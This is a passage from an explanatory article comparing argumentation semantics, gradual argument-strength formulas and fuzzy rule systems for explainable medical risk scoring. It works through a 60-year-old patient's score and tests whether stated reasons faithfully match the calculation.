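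An advantage of the method is that someone who can read the clinician's preferences can find this error without mathematics. But rerunning the algorithm on the printed attacks would not reveal it, because 50.0 is the correct result for the wrong graph. Both versions accept nine arguments and give plausible scores, so a reader has to compare every arrow with what the clinician said, which is easy with eight attacks but tedious with hundreds. The wrong labels would also change the score about eight times as much as reinstatement does.

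### Cycles and other semantics

The woman's graph has no cycles, so the algorithm reaches a decision about every argument. Dung illustrates a cycle with an example about Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, which suggests that he was. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, but it is empty unless at least one argument has no attackers (Xu and Luo, 2026, *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*).

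Preferred semantics is less cautious. A preferred extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that defend all members of the set, to which no more arguments can be added without breaking these conditions. Every framework has at least one, and the Nixon example has two, one for each argument. A program that has to produce a single score must then choose between them or combine them. Longo and colleagues choose the extension with the most arguments, and average the scores if several are equally large. They argue that a larger set without conflicts carries more consistent information, though they accept that other justifications are possible.

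This rule can give strange results. Suppose the clinician added that the HDL argument for no risk and the hypertension argument for extremely high risk exclude each other, so that each attacks the other. The woman could then get any of these scores:

| Semantics | Accepted arguments with a risk level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 7 | 375 / 7 = 53.6 |
| Preferred, with hypertension | 8 | 475 / 8 = 59.4 |
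| Preferred, with HDL | 9 | 400 / 9 = 44.4 |

Choosing the largest extension gives a score of 44.4. Only the hypertension argument defeats the age argument, so rejecting hypertension reinstates age and makes that extension larger. The program would ignore the woman's hypertension partly because she is 60, which a doctor would be unlikely to accept as a reason.

Grounded semantics avoids such choices but may not produce a score. In their 2022 study, Rizzo and Longo calculated how far to trust Wikipedia editors, using statistics such as how often they edit. In one of two knowledge bases, they treated rules that supported different levels of trust as conflicting. Grounded semantics, without argument strengths, then gave no score to 51.3% of editors of the Italian Wikipedia and 50.4% of editors of the Portuguese one. The expert systems gave no score to the same percentages, because all the attackers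 in that knowledge base are themselves rules, so both methods need at least one active rule that nothing attacks. The fuzzy systems gave no score to between 3% and 5% of editors, while preferred semantics scored everyone.

Rizzo and Longo count missing scores as a disadvantage. For a medical decision, though, reporting that the expert's rules conflict may be more honest than settling the conflict by counting arguments. When Rizzo and Longo gave the arguments different strengths, grounded semantics could score every editor, but it did worse at ranking award-winning editors above the rest.

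Preferred semantics also requires more computation. Rizzo and Longo say that the time needed for grounded semantics grows in proportion to the number of arguments, while for preferred semantics it can grow exponentially. In *Computing Preferred Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, Cerutti, Dunne and colleagues (2013) note that questions such as whether an argument belongs to some extension are intractable under most semantics. They compute preferred extensions by translating the task into a logic problem for a general-purpose solver. Cycles cause much of the difficulty. According to *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (2011), such questions can be answered quickly for graphs without cycles, and if removing k arguments would eliminate all the cycles, the time grows with 3^k, which is a factor of 9 for two arguments and 243 for five.

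A computer can easily handle a clinician's graph with a few cycles, but a person may not be able to follow the result. A doctor can check that a set of arguments defends itself by going through its attackers one by one, but would have to search through the alternatives to check that no other set would do as well.

Ranking-based semantics does not divide arguments into accepted and rejected ones, but orders them from best to worst. One version, the categoriser, gives a value of 1 to any argument without attackers and calculates the value of every other argument a as follows:

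Cat(a) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the values of a's attackers)

For the woman, the waist-to-hip argument gets 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the body-mass argument gets 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The white-cell argument has three attackers and gets 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. In the 2022 study, Rizzo and Longo averaged only the best-ranked arguments. Eight of the woman's arguments have the top value of 1, and their average gives a score of 53.1, the same as the expert system's.

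The two methods agree whenever at least one argument for a risk level has no attackers, because any argument with an attacker gets less than 1. A reinstated argument therefore never enters the average. On the simpler Wikipedia knowledge base, the published results for the categoriser are identical to those for the expert system that took a plain average. The categoriser always produces a ranking when there are cycles, but the values are harder to explain. In the Nixon example, both arguments get 0.618, the positive solution of x = 1 / (1 + x).

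Rizzo and Longo concede that preferred and ranking-based semantics, among other things, could make an argument-based system hard to follow. Their case for explainability is therefore strongest for grounded semantics on graphs with few cycles, where the results are also closest to an expert system's.

### The objection about sharp cut-offs

The argument-based system has the same sharp cut-offs as the expert system. A patient with the same readings as this woman, except for a cholesterol of 6.19, would also score 52.8. If her cholesterol fell to 6.18 and no other rule became active, her score would drop to 375 / 8 = 46.9. A defender of fuzzy rules can reasonably say that no argument-based explanation makes such a jump sensible.

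The simpler fuzzy calculation, a weighted average, supports this objection better than Rizzo and Longo's own fuzzy system, in which this woman's hypertension makes her cholesterol irrelevant to her score. With the weighted average, her score would fall gradually from 58.8 to 52.2 as the degree of truth of "her cholesterol is high" fell from 0.92 to 0.

Attacks can also make the score jump at a cut-off that is easy to overlook. If the woman's insulin rose just above 12.26, the waist-to-hip argument would be accepted again and defeat the body-mass argument, and the score would fall from 52.8 to 50.0. Insulin supports no risk level in her case, so it is not part of the average, and an explanation that listed only the accepted arguments would omit it.

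The objection applies less to the Dublin researchers' later systems, in which an argument's value varies with the reading. In the mental-workload study by Longo and colleagues, low mental demand covers ratings from 0 to 33 and supports a workload in the same range, and the next rule starts at 33. A demand of 32 gives a workload of 32 and a demand of 34 gives 34, so the workload does not jump between the two rules. To do the same for cholesterol, the clinician would have to specify how quickly the risk rises above 6.19, which is much the same information as a membership function contains. Attacks would still be all-or-nothing, because Longo and colleagues do not allow one argument to partially refute another.

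### More compact graphs

A graph with hundreds of attacks is hard to read even without cycles. *A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks* (Rizzo and Longo, 2023) proposes a more compact kind, the extended argumentative decision graph (xADG). An xADG needs fewer arguments and attacks than the earlier kind of graph it extends because each argument can have several premises, joined by "and" or "or", instead of just one.

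Rizzo and Longo first train a decision tree on data and turn its branches into a graph of one-premise arguments. They then shrink the graph in two ways:

- They merge two arguments into one, with "or" between the premises, if both have the same conclusion, attackers and targets.
- They remove an argument that only attacks others, and add the opposite of its premise to each of its targets.

They also describe a way to remove a single attack by adding a negative premise to the attacked argument. They do not use it, partly because an arrow shows the conflict more clearly.

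On census data, an earlier method produced 21 arguments and 78 attacks, while the xADGs had about nine arguments and seven attacks, with similar accuracy. On car data, a decision tree with about 27 nodes became a graph with about nine arguments and nine attacks. Each argument had 2.6 premises on average, while a path through the tree had about five steps. But a reader may have to consider several arguments and their attacks to reach a conclusion from the graph, whereas a tree always requires following only one path. Rizzo and Longo conclude that the size comparison is not decisive, and leave tests with users to future work.

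The same changes would make the woman's graph easier to read in some ways. "No cardiovascular disease" only attacks the anticoagulant argument, so one could remove it and write "if the patient takes anticoagulants and has cardiovascular disease, then the risk is medium". Adding "and insulin is above 12.26" to the waist-to-hip argument would stop it from applying to her, so nothing would attack the body-mass argument. The score would still be 52.8, but no argument would have to be reinstated. An expert system with these rewritten rules would also give 52.8, so the original difference between the two methods came from how someone had written a single exception.

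Merging arguments is riskier because xADGs are meant for choosing a class, not for averaging. In the woman's graph, one could merge HbA1c with iron, since both support low risk and neither is involved in any attack. One could also merge monocytes with lymphocytes, since both support medium risk and attack only the white-cell argument. After both merges, each pair would count once in the average instead of twice, and the score would rise from 52.8 to 400 / 7 = 57.1. To keep the original score, the program would have to record how many arguments each merged argument replaced.

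## Giving arguments numerical strengths

In Rizzo and Longo's argument-based system, numbers matter only at the end, when the program averages the surviving arguments. Other researchers give each argument in the graph a starting score, usually between 0 and 1, which its attackers lower and its supporters raise. The result is the argument's final strength. A program can then output the strength of one central argument, such as "this patient has a high risk of dying".

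Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, define a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework as a set of four things:

QBAF = (X, R⁻, R⁺, τ)

X is a set of arguments. R⁻ contains the pairs (a, b) in which a attacks b, and R⁺ contains the pairs in which a supports b. The function τ gives each argument a starting score. "Bipolar" means that the framework includes both attacks and supports, whereas Dung's frameworks have only attacks.

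A semantics for such a graph calculates a final strength for every argument. If the graph has no cycles, the program needs only one pass through it. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their starting scores, and ends with the central argument.

### DF-QuAD

*Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced DF-QuAD, a widely used semantics designed to fix a fault in an older method, QuAD. One of the paper's examples is a choice between two ways of controlling the ventilation in a dining room. Letting the users control it had a strength of 0.950, because of an argument that this would make them more satisfied. Then someone objected that careless users cause losses, and QuAD cut the strength to 0.675.

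The drop was so large because QuAD switched to averaging as soon as an option had both supporters and attackers. The published figures fit a starting score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.9 and an attacker of strength 0.2. With the same starting score and supporter, even an attacker of almost no strength would have cut the result to about 0.725. DF-QuAD gives 0.850 with the attacker of strength 0.2, and the drop shrinks to zero as the attacker gets weaker.

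Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, set out the calculation. The program first combines the strengths of the supporters. For two supporters with strengths a and b, the combined support is

a + b − ab

and the program adds any further supporters one at a time in the same way. It combines the attackers separately with the same formula. Let v be the starting score, S the combined support and A the combined attack. The final strength is

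v + (1 − v)(S − A) if S is greater than A

v − v(A − S) otherwise

Support therefore moves the strength part of the way from v to 1, and attack moves it part of the way from v to 0.

Suppose an argument starts at 0.5 and has one attacker of strength 0.6 and two supporters of strengths 0.4 and 0.5. The combined support is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.7. This exceeds the attack by 0.1, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

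The formula for combining supporters, a + b − ab, is the same as "or" in the product version of fuzzy logic, which Rizzo and Longo's fuzzy system used to group rules. A clinician who can't explain why fuzzy rules should be combined this way will therefore have the same difficulty with arguments.

DF-QuAD treats partial exceptions more sensibly than that fuzzy system. When an argument has one attacker and no supporters, its final strength is v(1 − A), where v is its starting score and A is the attacker's strength. If the fuzzy degrees of truth were used as starting scores, the 60-year-old woman's low insulin would reduce the strength of her waist-to-hip argument from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.43 = 0.11, whereas the fuzzy rule stayed at 0.25. Starting scores that vary with the readings would also remove the sharp cut-offs, but setting them would again require something like membership functions.

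At the other extreme, DF-QuAD can reproduce the accept-or-reject method. According to Rago and colleagues, if every starting score is 1 and there are no supporters, the arguments in the grounded extension get a strength of 1 and all others get 0. For the woman's graph, these settings give the same nine arguments for a risk level as before.

### The same graph under other semantics

Munro, Bloch and Lesot (2026), in *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, describe three semantics as the most common: DF-QuAD, Quadratic Energy and the Euler-based semantics. Quadratic Energy simply adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. If the difference is d, it then calculates

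E = d² / (1 + d²)

and moves the strength from the starting score towards 1 by the fraction E if d is positive, or towards 0 if d is negative. In the example above, d = 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.3, so E = 0.09 / 1.09 = 0.083, and the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.541.

That is close to DF-QuAD's 0.55, but with a stronger attacker the two semantics can move the argument's strength in opposite directions from its starting value. If the attacker's strength is 0.8 instead of 0.6, it exceeds the combined support of 0.7 that DF-QuAD uses, so the argument's strength falls to 0.45. Quadratic Energy uses the total support of 0.9, which is greater than the attack, so the strength rises slightly to 0.505.

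The table compares all three semantics on several graphs in which the central argument starts at 0.5. The Euler-based semantics uses the same difference d as Quadratic Energy, but calculates the strength as 1 − (1 − v²) / (1 + v·eᵈ).

| Graph | DF-QuAD | Quadratic Energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters 0.4 and 0.5, attacker 0.6 | 0.550 | 0.541 | 0.552 |
| Supporters 0.4 and 0.5, attacker 0.8 | 0.450 | 0.505 | 0.517 |
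| Supporters 0.2 and 0.8, attackers 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.465 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Supporters 0.1 and 0.2, attacker 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.368 | 0.411 |
| The 60-year-old woman | 0.749 | 0.958 | 0.948 |

The third graph comes from Munro and colleagues, who explain that DF-QuAD favours the side with the strongest single argument. The fourth, a small debate about AI and employment, comes from *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* by Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), who count such differences among the main problems with existing semantics.

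The last row is an illustration with invented starting scores. It uses the nine arguments that survive under grounded semantics. The central argument is that the woman has a high risk of dying. Her HDL cholesterol, which points to no risk, attacks it with a strength of 0.5. The other eight support it, with strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 for low, medium, high or extremely high risk. On a scale from 0 to 100, she would score 75 with DF-QuAD and 96 with Quadratic Energy. These scores measure how well the arguments support one claim, so they can't be compared with her earlier score of 52.8, which was an average risk level. The 21-point gap between the two methods is far larger than the third of a point that separated Rizzo and Longo's argument-based system from an expert system, and medical knowledge does not help to narrow it.

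Different semantics often lead to the same choice between options even when they calculate different strengths. In *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that feeds a patient and has to choose between a slow and a fast pace. They varied the starting scores of six arguments about this choice in 30,000 random ways. Quadratic Energy and the Euler-based semantics led to the same pace in 96% to 98% of cases, depending on how the scores were set. DF-QuAD matched each of them in only 81% to 85%, so using it instead of either one would have changed the robot's pace in at least one case in seven.

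Cycles cause a different problem here than in Dung's frameworks. The program has to recalculate the strengths repeatedly until they settle, and sometimes they never do. Under one of Alfano and colleagues' semantics, the strength of an argument in a small cyclic graph alternates forever between 1 and 0.5. Under their semantics, the strengths settled for at least 95% of the graphs in a standard test set.

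### What a strength should and should not do

With so many possible formulas, researchers have tried to agree on principles that any reasonable one should satisfy. These are some of the best known:

- **Stability:** an argument that nothing attacks or supports keeps its starting score.
- **Neutrality:** an argument with a strength of 0 has no effect on others.
- **Monotony:** adding a supporter never lowers a strength, and adding an attacker never raises it.
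- **Reinforcement:** making a supporter stronger never lowers a strength, and making an attacker stronger never raises it.
- **Franklin's principle:** an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out.
- **Duality:** attack and support have equally large effects in opposite directions.
- **Open-mindedness:** enough strong attackers or supporters can bring a strength close to 0 or 1, wherever it started.

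Baroni and colleagues collected 29 such properties from earlier work and showed that two broader principles imply them all. Balance requires an argument's strength to differ from its starting score only if its attackers and supporters are unequal. Monotonicity requires the strength to rise with the starting score and the supporters, and to fall with the attackers.

Monotony and reinforcement matter most to a reader because they make the graph usable without doing the arithmetic. A doctor who sees an arrow labelled "supports" can tell that removing the argument will not raise the score. Without this guarantee, the labels could be misleading even if every number were correct.

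An average can fall when weak supporting evidence is added, which is why the woman's slightly raised HbA1c lowered her earlier scores. If the clinician enters HbA1c as a weak supporter of "high risk", it can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. This is an advantage of numerical strengths over the Dublin system.

The guarantee covers only the direction of an argument's effect, not its size. In the illustration above, the HbA1c argument raises the woman's score by half a point with Quadratic Energy but by only 0.03 of a point with DF-QuAD, where hypertension and high cholesterol have already brought the combined support close to 1. The guarantee also covers only one arrow at a time. An argument that supports an attacker lowers the central argument's strength, and Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2026), in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their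 Principles*, show that two arguments that each lower a strength can raise it together.

DF-QuAD satisfies monotony, but further evidence can stop having any effect. If an argument has both an attacker and a supporter of strength 1, its strength stays at its starting score no matter how many other arguments attack or support it. The Euler-based semantics violates duality and open-mindedness. Under it, an argument's strength can't fall below the square of its starting score, so an argument that starts at 0.9 can't fall below 0.81, however many strong arguments attack it.

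Quadratic Energy satisfies every principle in the list, but Alfano and colleagues still object to it. An argument that starts at 1 and has two attackers of strength 1 ends at 0.2. With 1,002 such attackers and 1,000 equally strong supporters, it still ends at 0.2 because the difference is still two, even though the sides are almost evenly matched. Alfano and colleagues propose dividing the squared difference by the total strength of both sides, or by that of the stronger side. With seven attackers and five supporters, one version of their formula gives 0.9.

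They report that their new semantics satisfy all twelve principles they consider. Franklin's principle, that equal reasons cancel out, is not among the twelve, and their own example violates it: adding five equal pairs of attackers and supporters raises the strength from 0.2 to 0.9. People who accept Franklin's principle will prefer Quadratic Energy, while those who think a nearly even split should leave an argument close to where it started will prefer the new formula. Both ideas are sensible, but no formula can satisfy both. Munro and colleagues tested 515 semantics from another new family on a single example, which gives some idea of how much freedom the principles leave.

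The principles take on another meaning when a graph explains a separate model, such as one that decides on loans. In their workshop slides *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, Potyka, Yin and Toni treat reinforcement as a form of faithfulness, meaning that a feature drawn as a supporter should increase the model's confidence. They point out that a graph with no arrows passes this test. A graph can also pass without showing, for instance, that a university degree matters to the model only when the applicant's income isn't high. Adding a combined argument for that case makes the graph more complete but harder to read.

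### Neural networks as arguments

Potyka (2020) showed in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* that a common kind of neural network is already a graph of this type. A feed-forward network consists of layers of units called neurons, and each layer passes numbers to the next. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. The neurons Potyka considers turn this total, z, into the output 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1.

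For a neuron with inputs 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, weights +1, +1 and −1, and a bias of 0, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the output is 1 / (1 + e^−0.3) = 0.574.

We can read this neuron as an argument graph by treating each input as an argument. Inputs with positive weights are supporters, and inputs with negative weights are attackers. A bias b corresponds to a starting score of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ), so a bias of 0 gives a starting score of 0.5. This renames the parts of the neuron without changing its calculation. The graph is the same as in the DF-QuAD example, but the strength is 0.574 instead of 0.55. If we also label the arrows with numbers to represent weights other than +1 and −1, the same translation works for every neuron in the network.

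A single neuron of this kind is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model. Many medical risk scores would therefore count as argumentation frameworks, although nobody designed them as arguments.

Networks also do well on the principles. Potyka found that this semantics satisfies all of those he considered almost perfectly, and more of them than DF-QuAD or the Euler-based semantics. The exceptions come from starting scores of exactly 0 or 1, which nothing can change. (On the employment debate, Alfano and colleagues print a strength of 0.62 for this semantics. That would mean that a strong attack and weak support had raised the argument above its starting score of 0.5, but their own formula gives 0.35.)

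Neither the form of a graph of arguments nor compliance with the principles therefore makes a model understandable. A network with the clinician's 51 biomarkers as inputs, two layers of 100 neurons each and one output would have 15,200 attacks and supports. Each attack would weaken its target and each support would strengthen it, but no doctor could follow the result. The arguments in the middle layers would also have no content, so a reader could learn that argument 47 strongly attacks argument 112 but not what either one means. Potyka himself wrote that such networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density".

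Prakken (2021) raises a related problem. In many applications, the points in these graphs are statements that can be true or false rather than arguments with premises and a conclusion. He argues that researchers must make clear what the points stand for before anyone can judge the principles. For example, "Her cholesterol is high" is not by itself a reason for anything. If a program gives it a strength of 0.92, that could mean that the statement is probably true, that it is a strong reason to worry, or that the reading is far above the cut-off.

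Defenders of numerical strengths want small graphs whose arguments mean something to people, and do not claim that every graph with such strengths is easy to read. In a medical graph, for example, some symptoms would support a diagnosis and others would attack it. Defenders see the link to neural networks as a way to get the numbers. An expert could draw a few arguments, and a program could use the training methods for networks to adjust the starting scores and weights to data. In *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* (2021), a program learns the graph as well. Other researchers explain a trained network by simplifying it into a smaller graph.

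This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. If a graph is understandable because it has ten arguments in a doctor's own words, then its size and vocabulary are the main reasons, and an expert system with ten such rules has the same advantages. The graph adds a picture of how the reasons oppose each other, but whether that helps people is still largely an open question. *Algorithms for Interpretable Machine Learning with Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Turk, 2025), a project description that Potyka supervised in Cardiff, lists experiments comparing how interpretable people find such models as a possible task. It also describes learning the graphs as a difficult search problem that currently relies on general-purpose methods.

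### Where the starting scores come from

Every argument's strength depends on the starting scores, and researchers do not agree on what those scores measure. Munro and colleagues note that an argument's starting score can stand for the votes it has received in an online debate, the bias of a neuron, or confidence in its source. In earlier systems that Civit and colleagues review, the scores came from experts, fixed criteria, users' votes or film critics' verdicts.

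Civit and colleagues propose deriving arguments' starting scores from a person's preferences, since people find it easier to rank arguments than to give each one a number. In the feeding example, the arguments concern safety, relaxation and enjoyment. They include the claims that the patient is vulnerable and must avoid stress, that fast eating carries a low risk of difficulty in swallowing, and that slow eating is boring and leaves less time with a visiting niece. If all the arguments start at 0.5, Quadratic Energy gives the slow pace 0.5 and the fast pace 0.505, so the robot feeds the patient quickly. If the safety arguments start at 0.75, the relaxation arguments at 0.5 and the enjoyment arguments at 0.25, the slow pace wins by 0.54 to 0.45.

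To turn a ranking into scores, the program gives the most preferred arguments a distance of 1. Going down the ranking, it adds a small step wherever one argument is preferred to the next and a larger step wherever it is much preferred. An argument at distance d then gets the score

low + (high − low) × (D − d) / (D − 1)

where D is the largest distance, and "high" and "low" are the scores of the most and least preferred arguments. Suppose the patient much prefers the safety arguments to those about relaxation, and slightly prefers these to the ones about enjoyment. With steps of 3 and 1, the distances are 1, 4 and 5. If the scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, the arguments about relaxation get 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.35.

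The patient supplies only the order and says which gaps are large. The designer still picks the range, and someone has to decide how many times larger a large gap is. Civit and colleagues found that the order of preference mostly determined the robot's choice, but that the range and gap size sometimes reversed it. *Integrating User Preferences into Gradual Bipolar Argumentation for Personalised Decision Support* (Battaglia, Baroni and colleagues, 2024) also uses preferences, but according to Civit and colleagues it starts from arbitrary scores and reduces those of the less preferred arguments. The new method makes the arbitrary part smaller and easier to see. Civit and colleagues have not yet tested it with users.

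Preferences are a sensible source of scores for the pace of a meal, because the right pace depends partly on what the patient cares about. But they don't suit a risk score, because the danger of the woman's hypertension doesn't depend on what she or her doctor would rather discuss. A clinician could instead rank the biomarkers by how well they predict death, and the same formula would turn that ranking into scores. The ranking would be a medical claim that needs evidence, though, and the spacing between the scores would be as hard to defend as the 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 of the earlier systems.

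Starting scores also make it easy to work backwards from a result, which Rago and colleagues present as a feature of DF-QuAD. In the ventilation example, their program can calculate that the two options would tie if the objection about careless users had a starting score of 0.05. An engineer who finds the result counterintuitive can use this to find which assumption to reconsider. But Rago and colleagues warn that working backwards is undesirable where manipulation could be a problem. A hospital that wanted fewer patients above a threshold could use the same calculation to choose its scores.

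## Checking that the stated reasons match the calculation

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the number, even if the judgement behind them is poor. For example, a hospital that picks its starting scores to keep patients below a threshold can still explain every result accurately, because those scores do produce the result. If the program's rules are open to inspection, anyone can check an explanation by removing a reason and recalculating the number.

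### Removing one reason at a time

The test has these steps:

1. Write down each stated reason and the direction in which it should move the score.
2. Delete the rule or argument behind one of the reasons, without changing the patient's data.
3. Run the whole calculation again, including the exceptions and attacks.
4. See whether the score moved, and whether it moved in the expected direction.
5. Put the reason back and repeat the test with the next one, then with pairs of reasons.

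The table applies the test to the 60-year-old woman. The fuzzy scores use Zadeh's logic and the mean of maxima.

| Deleted reason (its risk level) | Expert system | Argument-based system | Fuzzy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 53.1 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| HDL cholesterol (no risk) | 60.7 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| Hypertension (extremely high) | 43.8 | 44.4 | 41.7 |
| Total cholesterol (extremely high) | 46.4 | 46.9 | 56.3 |
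| C-reactive protein (high) | 46.9 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| Monocytes (medium) | 53.6 | 53.1 | 58.3 |
| HbA1c (low) | 57.1 | 56.3 | 56.3 |

Suppose her doctor tells her that high cholesterol is one of the reasons for her score. That is true in the argument-based system, where her score falls from 52.8 to 46.9 without it, but not in the fuzzy system. There, her hypertension already sets "extremely high risk" to 1, and adding cholesterol's 0.92 leaves it at 1 under all three versions of fuzzy logic that Rizzo and Longo tried. A printout of the active rules would still list the cholesterol rule as almost completely true, so the list could be accurate and still mislead her about what produced her score.

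A defender of the fuzzy system could reply that cholesterol is a backup that would matter if she did not have hypertension, which is true with the centroid method but not with the mean of maxima. Deleting hypertension leaves "extremely high risk" at 0.92 while the other levels are at 1, and the mean of maxima ignores everything below the maximum. The score therefore falls to 41.7, and deleting cholesterol as well does not change it further.

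This is a point in favour of arguments over Rizzo and Longo's fuzzy system, but not over fuzzy rules in general. The simpler weighted average of her fuzzy rules does fall when cholesterol is left out, and the expert system also passes the test.

In the monocyte row, whether monocytes affected this woman's score depends on the choice of logic. With Zadeh's logic, deleting monocytes reduces "medium risk" to the 0.76 of the lymphocyte rule, so medium risk drops out of the average and the score rises to 58.3. With Łukasiewicz's logic, lymphocytes and body mass index add up to more than 1 even without monocytes, so the score stays at 56.3.

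The third step of the test is easy to get wrong because removing an argument can reinstate another that it suppressed. Only hypertension suppresses the age argument, so removing hypertension reinstates age and gives a score of 44.4. Averaging the other eight accepted arguments without age would incorrectly give 46.9. Of the 8.3 points that hypertension contributes, 2.4 come from suppressing the age argument, which isn't on the list of accepted arguments. Removing C-reactive protein likewise reinstates the antinuclear antibody argument.

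Deleting a rule is also different from changing a reading. If the woman's HDL cholesterol were low instead of high, the HDL rule would stop applying, but another rule might start to apply. The deletion test shows how the program used the data it had. Finding out how another patient would score, or the same patient after treatment, requires changing the data.

A doctor who wants a short explanation might mention only hypertension and total cholesterol. Both pass the deletion test in the argument-based system, but those two arguments alone give a score of 100. To explain why the score is close to 50, the doctor also has to mention some of the arguments that lower it. A reverse test, which keeps the stated reasons and deletes everything else, is therefore also useful.

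### Reasons that push the wrong way

Deleting HbA1c raises the woman's score in the expert and argument-based systems because both take an average. If n arguments have an average value of m, adding an argument with value v changes the average by

(v − m) / (n + 1)

so the score rises only if v is above the average of the others. For cholesterol the change is (100 − 46.9) / 9 = +5.9, and for HbA1c it is (25 − 56.25) / 9 = −3.5.

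The effect also occurs with stronger evidence. A patient with only two accepted arguments, both for extremely high risk, has a score of 100. If a blood test then adds an argument for high risk, worth 75, the score falls to 275 / 3 = 91.7, even though the patient now has three reasons for concern instead of two.

Whether an explanation of the 91.7 is faithful depends on its wording. It would be true to say that the blood test pulled the score towards 75, but false to say that it raised the score, even though the argument supports high risk. The 60-year-old woman's C-reactive protein, also worth 75, does raise her score, because her other arguments have a lower average. A program that said every argument for high risk "raises your risk score" would therefore be right about her but wrong about the sicker patient.

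To fix this, the program could run the deletion test itself and choose its wording from the result. That would make the explanation faithful, but a supporter could still lower a strength. Alternatively, the designer could replace the average with a semantics in which a supporter never lowers a strength, such as DF-QuAD. With a starting score of 0.5 and two supporters of strength 0.8, adding a third of strength 0.6 raises the DF-QuAD score from 98.0 to 99.2 on a scale of 100.

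### Fuzzy rules that fire together

People often explain a fuzzy system's output by quoting a single rule. *Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule based classification systems* gives a typical example, in which a flower is an *Iris setosa* because the length and width of its sepals and petals are all low. In *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*, Mendel and Bonissone (2021) objected that quoting one rule can mislead, because the output usually comes from several rules firing together. They preferred to say that the conditions of a small group of rules are associated with the output, rather than give any one rule as the reason for it.

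The woman's fuzzy score of 56.25 combines four risk levels, and none of her rules has that number as its conclusion. The hypertension rule alone would explain a score of 100, not 56.25.

The objection applies equally to the argument-based system, whose score is an average of nine arguments. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) had already argued that a single rule may be understandable while many interacting rules are hard to follow, and conceded that other methods share this problem. Many fuzzy systems also combine their rules' outputs in a complicated way, which is a problem more specific to them.

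*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) takes a more favourable view. It treats fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules as self-explanatory, so that only the calculation of the output needs interpreting, and it considers that interpretation undoubtedly faithful. This is reasonable if the interpretation is a complete record of the calculation. But the calculation is a large exception to self-explanation, since it is the step in which the woman's cholesterol disappears.

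One response to the problem is to build systems that decide each case by a single rule. Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules*, used such a system to study how a neural network groups texts, including 51 comments by stroke patients about their rehabilitation. They chose the best-matching rule for each text and noted that using several would make the system harder to interpret. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) describes FRR, a 2025 method that also decides each case by one rule and aims for very few rules in total.

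Quoting the winning rule is then correct, but it may not tell the reader why that rule won. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues multiply each rule's degree of truth by a "dominance score" calculated from the training data. In one of their rule sets for the patients' comments, these scores range from 0.02 to 0.42. If a rule with a score of 0.42 is true to a degree of only 0.2, its match is 0.084, which beats a completely true rule with a score of 0.07. A reader who saw only the wording and the degrees of truth would expect the completely true rule to win.

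A single winning rule is also better suited to choosing a class than to calculating a risk score. If the winning rule alone determined the woman's score, the score could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100.

Other methods select what to report without changing the calculation. *Fingrams*, which predates Mendel and Bonissone's article, maps the rules that fire together and uses the map to identify the most significant ones. The classifiers in *Explainable Constrained Type 2 Fuzzy Classification Systems* produce an interval instead of a single number and report which rules are responsible for each end. The regions that Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues use to translate fuzzy rules into ordinary ones could also help, because each region corresponds to one combination of active rules, and quoting a single rule is safe where no other rule is active.

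*Local explanations of information aggregation with fuzzy linguistic rules* divides the output among the inputs instead of selecting rules. The method averages how sensitive the output is to each input along a straight line from a starting point to the patient's actual data. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the change in the output between those two points.

Suppose a rule has two conditions, true to degrees of 0.8 and 0.5, and the program multiplies them to get 0.4. If both degrees start at 0, each condition contributes 0.2. If the first starts at 0.8 instead, the second contributes the whole 0.4. Someone has to choose the starting point, and an honest explanation would include that choice. The method also needs an output that changes smoothly, so it would not work with the mean of maxima, which stays flat and then jumps.

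### How much each argument contributes

When arguments have numerical strengths, researchers use similar methods to calculate how much each argument contributes to the strength of a central one. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, define three kinds of attribution:

- **Removal-based:** the central argument's strength minus the strength it would have if the contributing argument were absent.
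- **Gradient-based:** the rate at which the central strength changes when the contributing argument's starting score changes slightly.
- **Shapley-based:** the average difference the contributing argument makes when one adds the arguments one by one, over every possible order.

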